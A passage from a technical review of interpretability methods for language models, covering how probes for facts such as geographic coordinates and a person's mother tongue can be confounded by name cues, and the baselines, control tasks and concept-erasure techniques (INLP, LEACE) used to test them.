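*World Properties without World Models* calculates that predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probes on Llama-2-7B reached only 0.88 on the same places. A high R² therefore doesn't show that a probe reads more than the country.

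Gurnee and Tegmark tested for the shortcut by leaving out one country at a time. A probe that had never seen a French place would have no latitude to assign to "in France". They did the same with states, New York boroughs and periods of time. For each place, they measured what share of all the predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. On this measure, called proximity error, lower is better and random guessing gives 0.5. The results for Llama-2-70B, averaged over the groups, were:

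| Data | Group left out | Error with the group in training | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but the error stayed far below 0.5. For New York boroughs, it came close to the error of random guessing. For dates, it barely changed.

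The predictions for left-out countries and states were usually in the right direction but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents relative positions and that the probe has to memorize how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that the model may instead encode membership in groups that cross borders. A feature for "in Southeast Asia", for example, would help a probe place Laos even if the probe's training data included no Laotian towns.

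Relative positions could also come from simple patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that models learn map-like arrangements because the names of nearby places appear together more often. On that account, the arrangement exists in the model but reflects which words occur together.

*World Properties without World Models* uses a stricter split that leaves whole continents out of the probe's training data. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.89 on random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than predicting the average. When the probe was trained without any places in the Americas, its median error on those places was about 152 degrees of longitude, almost halfway around the globe.

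I would not take this as proof that the model has no map. A probe trained without the Americas has hardly any examples that far west, and a linear probe can fail outside the range of its training data even if the model encodes the information. The same applies to dates. Leaving out large blocks of history, each with a fifth of the historical figures, reduced R² for the year of death from 0.78 to 0.19. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a single century, the probe was usually still trained on the centuries on either side.

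A probe's failure on a held-out group can also mean that the model encodes that group differently. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests for this with small models and an invented region called Atlantis. It trains probes only on cities outside Atlantis and applies them to cities inside it. Large errors would indicate that the model stores Atlantis cities in a different part of its activation space, where the probe's directions don't apply.

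Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar check by leaving whole types of things out of the training data, such as all natural landmarks. For world places, the error in Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so most types of place seem to share the same directions. For songs, films and books, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

Mother tongue needs a different split because it is a category, not a number. A classifier trained without the label "German" can't predict it, so leaving out all German speakers would not be a useful test. It works better to leave out a country with several languages, such as Switzerland, because the training data can still contain speakers of German, French and Italian. But Swiss people's names often match their mother tongue, so a probe that relies on names could still do well on them.

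A harder test leaves one type of name out of the training set. For example, a researcher could train the probe on people without Turkish-sounding names, then test it on native German speakers who have them. A probe that had only learned which names go with German would have no basis for predicting "German", unless that was its most common prediction. Including native Turkish speakers with similar names in the test would check for this default, provided the training set contains some Turkish speakers whose names don't sound Turkish.

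## Recall and guessing leave different traces

Testing a probe on people with misleading names can show that the probe relies on names, but not how the language model reaches an answer. The model outputs the same word whether it recalled the fact or guessed from the name. Saynova and colleagues collected clear cases of recall and of guessing, then compared which token positions the answers depend on.

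### Sorting answers by their source

Their method, called PRISM, applies three criteria to each answer:

1. **Fact completion.** The answer has to be the right kind of thing, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace.
2. **Confidence.** The answer has to survive rewording. It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question, and as unconfident if it appears for only one.
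3. **No heuristics.** The answer has to come from the fact, and not from a surface cue.

Nobody can observe the third criterion directly, so the researchers combined two indirect signs, cues and the subject's fame. They used three filters to detect cues. Two, adapted from Poerner and colleagues, detect names that contain the answer and names that suggest it. The third replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and flags the answer if it is still among the model's top ten predictions, since the wording alone may have produced it. For fame, the researchers assumed that the model probably never memorized facts about subjects with a Wikipedia page-view score below 1,000 for 2019.

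The criteria define four scenarios:

| Scenario | Cases collected | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Correct, confident answers about popular subjects, with no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics recall | Confident answers about invented subjects, with one type of cue found | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan |
| Guesswork | Unconfident answers about obscure real subjects | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio |
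| Generic language modeling | Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the |

A model cannot recall facts about the invented subjects. For questions about people, the researchers generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each that sound German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese, and checked that none exactly matched an entry in the database Wikidata. Some of the answers have nothing to do with the name. For example, GPT-2 XL answered that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada, which is also one of its likely answers when the subject is just "He".

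Angela Merkel would fit none of PRISM's four groups. If the model confidently gives her citizenship as German, the name filter excludes her from the exact recall group, and she isn't an invented person. PRISM compares clear extremes and leaves out cases in which a person's name suggests the correct answer, which are the ones that cause trouble for a probe.

### How much of the standard test set is recall?

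Saynova and colleagues also ran their filters on the 1,209 statements from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Much of the early evidence about the last subject token comes from these statements. The filters flagged 510 of them (42%): 335 for the wording of the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both. About 365 of the 1,209 concern subjects below the popularity threshold, which is also a warning sign. Only about 478 have neither problem.

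A cue was available for each of the 510 statements, but the model may still have recalled many of the facts. The name filter flagged most of the roughly 200 statements about people to which it applied. It checks whether the answer is among the model's top ten associations with a name, so it would also flag statements about many French politicians whose nationality the model has learned.

A second check gives firmer evidence of guessing, but for far fewer statements. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings should make an answer less likely if the answer depends on the subject. For 22 statements, the noise made the answer more likely, and 18 of these had already been flagged for their wording. One pattern among them ends in "is affiliated with the religion of", and the answer is always "Islam". For 37 other statements, the noise lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. These include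 prompts that end in "plays the sport of ice", where the next word is "hockey" no matter who the player is. The two groups together make up about 5% of the statements. This check can't detect guesses based on a person's name, because the noise destroys the cue in the name along with the person's identity.

### Positions that matter for each scenario

The researchers then repeated causal tracing and attention knockout, the two methods behind the classic account of recall, on each scenario separately. For causal tracing they divided the effect of restoring an activation by the total damage that the noise had done:

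normalized effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / |P_clean − P_noisy|

P is the answer's probability in each run. Because of the division, answers with probabilities of 10% and 90% get the same weight. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Where restoring MLP outputs helps most | Loss when the final token can't attend to the name | Loss when it can't attend to the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
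| Exact fact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | 15% |
| Heuristics recall | No decisive position | Little or none | 20% |
| Guesswork | Final token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modeling | Final token, late layers | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall shows the peak that Meng and colleagues found at the end of the name. Causal tracing on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters led to the same conclusions.

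The peak also appears in a mixed sample of 330 recalled answers, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses, so the last subject token again looks decisive even though 67% of the sample wasn't recall. The recalled answers have the strongest effects and dominate the average, even more so without the normalization. Saynova and colleagues say only that an average can't rule out the same problem in the earlier studies. The knockout results suggest that it did occur, because the losses that Geva and colleagues measured, both for the name and for the other tokens, lie between those for recall and those for guesswork.

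The heuristics row combines answers cued by the wording with answers cued by the name. Hiding the name from the final token raised the probability of answers cued by the wording, presumably because the name was only a distraction, and slightly lowered the probability of those cued by the name. The small drop is surprising for an answer such as "Japan", which the model would be unlikely to give for a German-sounding name.

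The method may explain part of this, because information suggesting "Japanese" could still pass through layers outside the blocked window, or through a word in between, such as "citizenship". Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need more analysis. Their other measurements suggest that MLPs at the final token produce the heuristic answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that name-based guesses ignore the name, but better evidence that they don't rely on a lookup at the name's last token.

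Two other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. The recalled answers concern popular subjects and the heuristic ones concern invented subjects, so comparing recall with guessing also compares familiar names with unfamiliar ones. The groups also differ in how probable their answers are. The main results use the most probable answers in each scenario, and low-probability answers showed larger effects at the final token.

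### Recognizing a scenario from its trace

To test whether the traces differ enough to tell the scenarios apart, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network with 50 hidden units on the causal tracing effects at every layer for the first and last subject tokens and the final prompt token. They used 750 examples of each scenario for training and 250 for testing. Accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing.

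For GPT-2 XL, the network correctly labeled 180 of the 250 recalled answers and mislabeled 52 of the rest as heuristics. Of the answers it labeled as recall, 80% were recalled, compared with 82% for Llama 2 7B. If a researcher used such a classifier to select recalled facts for a probe, about one in five of the selected answers would not be recalled, and more if recall were rarer than in this balanced test.

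The scores may also be somewhat inflated. The 1,322 examples of recall in GPT-2 XL are rewordings of only 191 facts, so the network could gain accuracy if the same fact appears in both training and testing. It may also have learned to separate famous subjects from invented ones, without detecting anything specific to recall.

The sorting has known weaknesses. The filters miss some guesses, since they found no cue in 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects. For example, the model assigned "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Popularity is only a proxy for whether a model has memorized a fact, because a model can have memorized an obscure person's birthplace and not a famous person's. The prompts also put the subject first, so recall might leave a different trace when the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel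 is". PRISM's seven relations, which include birthplace, citizenship and field of work, don't include mother tongue.

### Directions for known and unknown entities

Another way to sort cases is by whether the model recognizes the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition at the last token of each name, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if Gemma 2 got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

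They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

Each d_j is a direction, a_j is its strength, and b is a constant vector. For any one activation, most of the strengths are zero. The researchers scored each direction by how selectively it was active:

separation score = share of known entities with a_j > 0 − share of unknown entities with a_j > 0

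For unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked directions by their lowest score across the four entity types and kept the top ones, which favors directions that work for all four. One direction is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The best directions were in the middle layers, and the team found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

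Attention heads that carry attributes to the final token attend more to the names of known entities than to the names of unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of a name reduced that attention, even for known entities. In the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, adding it at the name and at the tokens that end the question made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities. The model also declined to give the birthplace of LeBron James, a known entity.

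However, the push was about twice as large as the activation itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced both the separation and the steering, then swapped in values that the direction takes on real questions. The swap reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference in refusal rates between known and unknown entities. The direction can still be used to sort cases before probing, since that only requires it to track recognition, but the small effect weakens the case for treating it as the switch between recall and refusal.

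A greater problem for sorting is that the labels can include guesses, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can get two attributes right without knowing the person. This would be especially likely in a study that labeled people by nationality and mother tongue, because a single surname can reveal both.

### Recognition without the fact

A model may recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Linear probes separated the famous from the invented almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. But when each model wrote five one-sentence descriptions of each famous athlete, the models got all five right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest.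 Grading that allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

So a probe for familiarity can score close to the maximum even in a model that gets hardly any answers entirely right. Separating right answers from wrong ones within the famous group was much harder, and results varied between models.

Recognition is also least dependable where names are most informative. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on invented biographies in which they controlled the link between surname and attribute. With probability ρ, a person got the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise a random one. If there are K possible attributes, the surname's attribute is therefore the true one with probability

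ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

Wang and colleagues then asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training text and of new people, made by changing only the middle names. Linear probes and other detectors had to tell true answers about the first group from made-up answers about the second. Some did well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose towards 0.9 and the models increasingly gave new people the birthplace that went with their surname. The same happened when the researchers continued training a real model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on such data. Sorting people by recognition is therefore likely to produce the most mistakes among those whose names match the attribute, such as Merkel.

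Wrong answers about familiar people can even come from the same process as recall. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates such errors from others by hiding the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions change. A wrong answer counts as associated with the subject if the change is larger than the average for correct answers. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 wrong answers met this test and 7,381 did not.

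Probes on the last subject token could tell correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.65. Wikipedia page views alone scored 0.87 and 0.48, so much of the probes' success with unassociated errors may come from how famous the subject is. This limits what the PRISM results can show about real people, because an answer can depend heavily on the name and still be wrong.

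### Where a probe would meet the guesses

Causal tracing and attention knockout measure effects on the model's output, not what a probe can detect. If the PRISM pattern holds for other relations, a probe in the late layers at the final prompt token should detect both recalled and guessed answers, because the model has to produce both there. The middle layers at the last token of the name seem a better place to probe for recalled facts.

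They do contain some name cues, though, and a probe can detect a cue even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. None of these studies trained probes for an attribute such as birthplace on cases sorted by PRISM, so nobody has measured how many guesses a probe would detect at each position.

For a fairly simple version of this test, a researcher could write at least five wordings of the mother-tongue question, keep the people for whom the model's answer is stable across them, and record whether each name suggests that answer. The researcher could then score probes at the last subject token and the final prompt token separately for recalled and name-based answers. People like Daniel Ceccaldi would again be the most useful, but the wording filter would still have to rule out that the model says "French" for everyone.

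## Baselines that show what a probe adds

Suppose a mother-tongue probe at "Merkel" is right for 85% of held-out people. If 80% of them speak German, a rule that always answers "German" is nearly as good. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore measures what the activations add:

added accuracy = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the strongest baseline

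A baseline is a simpler predictor that shows how well one particular shortcut works. Researchers should follow *Why2Speak* (2026) and choose the probe's best layer without using the test data.

How much a probe appears to add can depend heavily on the baseline. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description conveyed. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but a classifier that used only the words got 54.6%, so the activations added nine points.

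| Baseline | What it helps rule out | What could still explain the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Uneven groups | Any cue |
| Shuffled labels | Luck | Any cue |
| One random label per word | Memorizing words one by one | Patterns that many words share, such as "-mann" |
| Classifier on the text alone | Patterns learnable from the training names | Associations the model learned from much more text |
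| Same probe on the embeddings | The vectors of single tokens | Combinations of name parts; the model's guesses |
| Same probe on an untrained model | Token information that any network passes along | The model's guesses |
| Same probe before the name is complete | Earlier text and the first name | The surname |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

For the shuffled-label baseline, researchers assign the training labels to people at random, retrain the probe and test it on the true labels. Accuracy should fall to about the level of guessing, and in the emotion study it was 10.6%. If researchers also repeat their search over layers and positions with shuffled labels, they can see how high a score the search produces by chance.

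A baseline that gives each person a random label and tests the probe on new people can't show whether the probe memorizes names. The probe could memorize the label of every person in the training set and still fail the test, because the new people's labels are unrelated to the ones it memorized.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test of memorization. They studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. They defined

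selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest was much better at memorizing. Even the linear probe memorized most of the random labels, although there were 45 to choose from.

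As a control for a mother-tongue probe, a researcher could assign each surname a random language, so that everyone called Schmidt gets "Polish". This works only if the training and test sets share surnames. Otherwise, control accuracy falls to chance and selectivity doesn't measure memorization. Assigning a random language to each name's last token would work better, because different surnames often end in the same token.

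A control can also preserve a known cue while breaking any other link between activations and labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the paper's main results beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

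The same idea would work for names. A researcher could shuffle the mother-tongue labels among people with German-sounding names, and separately among people with Italian-sounding names. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which language usually goes with each type of name, but nothing about individuals. If a probe trained on the true labels does better, the difference would come from information beyond the type of name.

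### A classifier that sees only the text

A text-only classifier is trained on the same labels and data split as the probe, but it takes the text as input instead of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. This baseline counts how often each word occurs, gives rare words more weight, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. The paper also reports results for word pairs, prompt length, and sequences of three to five characters, which worked best. Character sequences are also a good choice for names, because they can capture endings such as "-mann".

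How much activations add over text depends on the property being detected. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a text classifier's AUROC for detecting flattering answers from Gemma-3-12B was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than a probe's. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detected toxic text and attempts to bypass safety rules with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98, but a method based on activations scored 13 points higher than word patterns at distinguishing positive from negative sentiment.

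The comparison is most informative when the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests written to suggest the wrong answer. The probes were right 79% of the time on the property each request targeted, compared with about 62% for three text-based classifiers. A mother-tongue probe could be tested the same way, using people whose names suggest the wrong language.

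A probe looks better when the text classifier it is compared with is weak. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier's AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labeled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. The problem is worse for names, because a classifier's training set of a few thousand people contains few Corsican surnames, while the language model's training data contains a great many names. A probe could beat the classifier just by reading the model's guess based on the name. The comparison would be fairer if the classifier were trained on a much larger list of names, including people outside the probe's dataset.

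### Embeddings, untrained models and earlier positions

Another baseline applies the same probe to the token embeddings, before the model's layers process them. *World Properties without World Models* tested this baseline on the places and historical figures in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. It also tested static word vectors, which older methods learn from which words occur near each other in text. Probes on these vectors predicted places' coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and historical figures' year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Probes on the embedding of a name's last token did about as well on coordinates and worse on year of death.

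The embedding of the last token contains nothing about the rest of the name, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens gives a stricter baseline, but in that study the averages from the two language models did only about as well as the static vectors. Activations from later layers did better, with a median error for year of death of 95 years for Llama-2, compared with 175 for one set of static vectors. Later layers therefore add information, though not necessarily recalled dates.

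Another baseline is a probe on a model whose layers have random weights. Even in such a model, the residual stream carries each token's embedding forward, and attention mixes tokens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on Pythia-160m, a very small model, keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the layers 100 times. Probes on the last layer of the randomized models still reached an R² of about 0.38, so comparing the trained model with an R² of zero would overstate what its trained layers contribute. In another experiment, probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on randomized versions of BERT.

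Accuracy alone can make a trained layer look barely better than an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy at predicting labels randomly assigned to each word, was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the trained layer was probably relying less on recognizing individual words.

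Because the causal mask hides later tokens, a probe at "Angela" can serve as a baseline without a second model. It measures what can be predicted from the first name and the earlier text. In a news article, a probe at the token just before the name measures what can be predicted from the earlier text alone, which may have mentioned Berlin. Neither baseline controls for the surname, which is usually the stronger cue.

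### Probing for the visible token

A researcher can also train a second probe on the same activations to see whether the suspected cue is readable there. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3-8B sequences that followed patterns such as ABBA, with "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. They trained a probe for the pattern on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so recognizing words could not help. A second probe predicted the last visible word. In the middle layers, the pattern became easier to read and the word harder.

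The first probe worked on a new vocabulary, which is good evidence that it was not just recognizing words. The drop in the second probe's accuracy is weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues probed only what each layer adds to the residual stream, and the word may still have been readable in the full activation. For mother tongue, the second probe should predict both the type of name and the exact token, since the first probe could use either as a cue.

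A second probe also helps explain why the first one fails. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared small models that encode word order differently, using lists that assigned objects to boxes. A probe for a box's place in the list scored 94.8% in the standard model and 82.7% in one variant, while a probe for the object paired with the box stayed at about 99%, so the variant had lost information about order specifically. If a mother-tongue probe fails at "Merkel" but an occupation probe succeeds on the same activation, the cause is unlikely to be a wrongly chosen token.

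### Nationality in a persona

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) used several of these baselines together in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*. They asked Gemma 3 4B to write 270 introductions to research articles while playing a British or Chinese academic. Each of the 45 writing prompts, which fell into three families, was paired with the same six personas, three British and three Chinese. They then trained a linear probe to predict the persona's nationality from activations averaged over the tokens the model wrote, excluding the prompt.

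| Test at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe, cross-validated | 96.8% |
| Probe, 54 held-out texts | 100% |
| Shuffled labels, mean of 100 runs | 49.9% |
| Text-only classifier, cross-validated | 37.1% |
| Probe trained on one prompt family, tested on another | 58.9% to 93.3% |

The shuffled-label result makes luck a very unlikely explanation. Jackson and colleagues call the 46.9-point difference "selectivity", but they shuffled labels across texts instead of giving each word a fixed random label, so the difference doesn't measure memorization as Hewitt and Liang's score does.

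The text-only baseline, which looks like the strongest support for the probe, scored only 37.1%, although guessing would give 50%. The way the texts were split may explain this. Each writing prompt produced three British and three Chinese texts on the same topic. If one British text is in the test set and the other five are in the training set, the topic's vocabulary appears in three Chinese training texts and only two British ones, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer. Keeping all texts from one prompt together would prevent this. The result suggests that simple word counts reveal little about nationality, but the probe's lead over text is better measured from 50% than from 37.1%.

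The text-only classifier also received only the model's output, not the prompt, which stated the nationality. Attention can carry "British" or "Chinese" from the prompt to every later token, so the probe may be detecting that word. Testing on other prompt families doesn't rule this out, because all three families used the same personas. It does show that the signal mostly persists when the topic and task change, since five of the six combinations scored above 84%. The exception was a probe tested on the more theoretical prompts.

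The study therefore shows that a probe can still read an assigned nationality while the model writes, but not that the model recalls anyone's nationality, because the personas had no names and the prompt stated the nationality. A probe that reads "German" at "Merkel" needs different baselines, especially one that tests how well the surname alone predicts nationality.

### Which words a relation probe relies on

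Baselines compare overall scores, but a linear probe's individual predictions can also be traced back to words. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber did this for probes that identify which of 16 relations a sentence expresses, such as "child" or "crosses". The probes read the outputs of attention heads just before the model names the second person or thing. Each output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so the probe's score splits the same way:

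TokenScore(j) = Σ_m Δw_m x_m(j)

Here x_m(j) is the part of the probe's input m that comes from token j, and Δw_m is the probe's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the others. A high score means the token pushed the probe towards its answer.

For a sentence about a bridge over a river, "crosses" reasonably scored highly, but so did "bridge", which only tends to accompany the relation. To see how common such cues were, Popovič and Färber calculated how typical each word was of each relation in the probe's training examples. Across four models, the average correlation between typicality and TokenScore was only 0.095 to 0.115. Still, nearly half of the evidence for the predicted relation came from words typical of it, and 5.3% to 7.7% of wrong predictions closely followed the typical words.

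They conclude that such words may contribute but don't appear to be the main factor. This caution is justified because the probe had only five training examples per relation, which makes the measure of typical words noisy and could lower the correlation. The method also explains the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. For the mother tongue relation, it could show that the evidence came from "Merkel", but not whether that evidence was a recalled fact about her or just the German sound of her surname.

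### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang favor probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite, using the most accurate probe available. They define the goal as measuring the information that an activation R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss)

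H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after. A better probe has a lower loss, so it estimates H(T | R) more closely. On this view, a weak probe only underestimates how much information the activation carries about the label.

Pimentel and colleagues also prove that a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself, as long as different inputs give different activations. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore succeed on almost any representation that preserves the text. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't offer a way to measure this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures it by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. A probe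 that needs a complicated rule or many examples gets a worse score.

The proof is a reason to limit the probe when testing for recalled facts. If the activation at "Merkel" identifies the name, a probe with its own store of facts about people could return "German" even if the language model had never learned Merkel's nationality.

Control tasks are an imperfect test of whether a probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels for words, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was less able than the other probes to learn the task by itself. The paper's explanation is that activations encode which word is present, so any good probe should be able to learn a label for each word. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the word is easy to read from the activations, not that the probe is too powerful.

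A larger probe doesn't always work out the answer itself. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models to add three-digit numbers and probed the models' activations at the equals sign. Both numbers were in the input, so a probe could conceivably have added them. But linear and nonlinear probes could read all three digits of the answer only when the model had to produce it as one token. When the model wrote the answer digit by digit, they could read only the next digit. The probes evidently depended on what the model had computed, although the activation at the equals sign may not have held enough information about the two numbers for a probe to add them.

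A probe can also be too limited. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe on single tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning predicted the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 31.9% accuracy, slightly better than chance. A probe that used attention to combine tokens reached 88.0%, but only 28.2% when trained on random labels. The gain may come from seeing more tokens rather than from a more complex classifier, but the linear probe alone would have missed the signal.

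A sensible way to probe for a person's mother tongue is to start with a linear probe at the last token of the name, then try a larger probe on the same activations, with no surnames shared between the training and test sets. If the larger probe does better only on people whose names suggest their actual mother tongue, it is probably just better at extracting language cues from names. Improvement on people with misleading names is better evidence that the linear probe missed information in the activations.

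## Removing a known confound from the activations

Baselines estimate how well a probe could do with a cue alone. A researcher who has labeled the cue can also remove it from the activations, retrain the probe and see whether it still works. For a mother-tongue probe at "Merkel", the test has four steps:

1. Label each person's name by type, such as German-sounding or Italian-sounding.
2. Using the training set, fit an eraser, a function that changes activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the type of name from them.
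3. Apply the eraser to the activations of everyone in the training and test sets.
4. Train a new linear probe for mother tongue on the erased activations, and test it on the held-out people.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) removes a numerical cue, prompt length, from the activations. Its probe predicts whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests, but prompt length alone also predicts this better than chance. The researchers therefore regress each dimension of the activation on prompt length, subtract the fitted values and train the probe on the remainder. There are two standard methods for categorical cues, such as types of name.

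### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP). For a cue with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict the cue from the activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w: h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. Now w · h′ = 0, so the classifier gives everyone the same answer.
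3. Train a new classifier on h′, and repeat.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common value.

Each round removes one dimension, at right angles to those already removed. One round is rarely enough. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that stores the cue twice, as (z, z), and a first classifier that uses only the first copy. Removing that classifier's direction leaves (0, z), from which a new classifier can recover the cue just as well. Jiang also tested small models that track things like the nesting of brackets, and found that a probe retrained after one direction was removed scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

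Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of a procedure to remove gender information from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

But INLP can remove far more than the cue. In one experiment on parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relationships between words less.

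### Least-squares concept erasure

The BERT experiment comes from *LEACE* (2023), in which Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly when erasure succeeds. A linear classifier can't use the activations to predict the cue if, and only if, every dimension of the activation has zero covariance with it:

Cov(h, z) = 0

Linearly removing a cue with two values gives both groups the same average activation. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every example had its group's average activation. With equal averages, the classifier would then give every example the same output, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

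Many transformations meet this condition. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W "whitens" the activations, which means it rescales them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations between dimensions. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the cue. In words:

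1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activation.
2. Keep only the part that lies along the directions correlated with the cue.
3. Undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

For a cue with two values, LEACE removes a single direction. For the 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17.

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, but a retrained classifier still identified the person's profession 78.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% before. The classifier therefore relied mostly on information other than linearly readable gender to identify professions.

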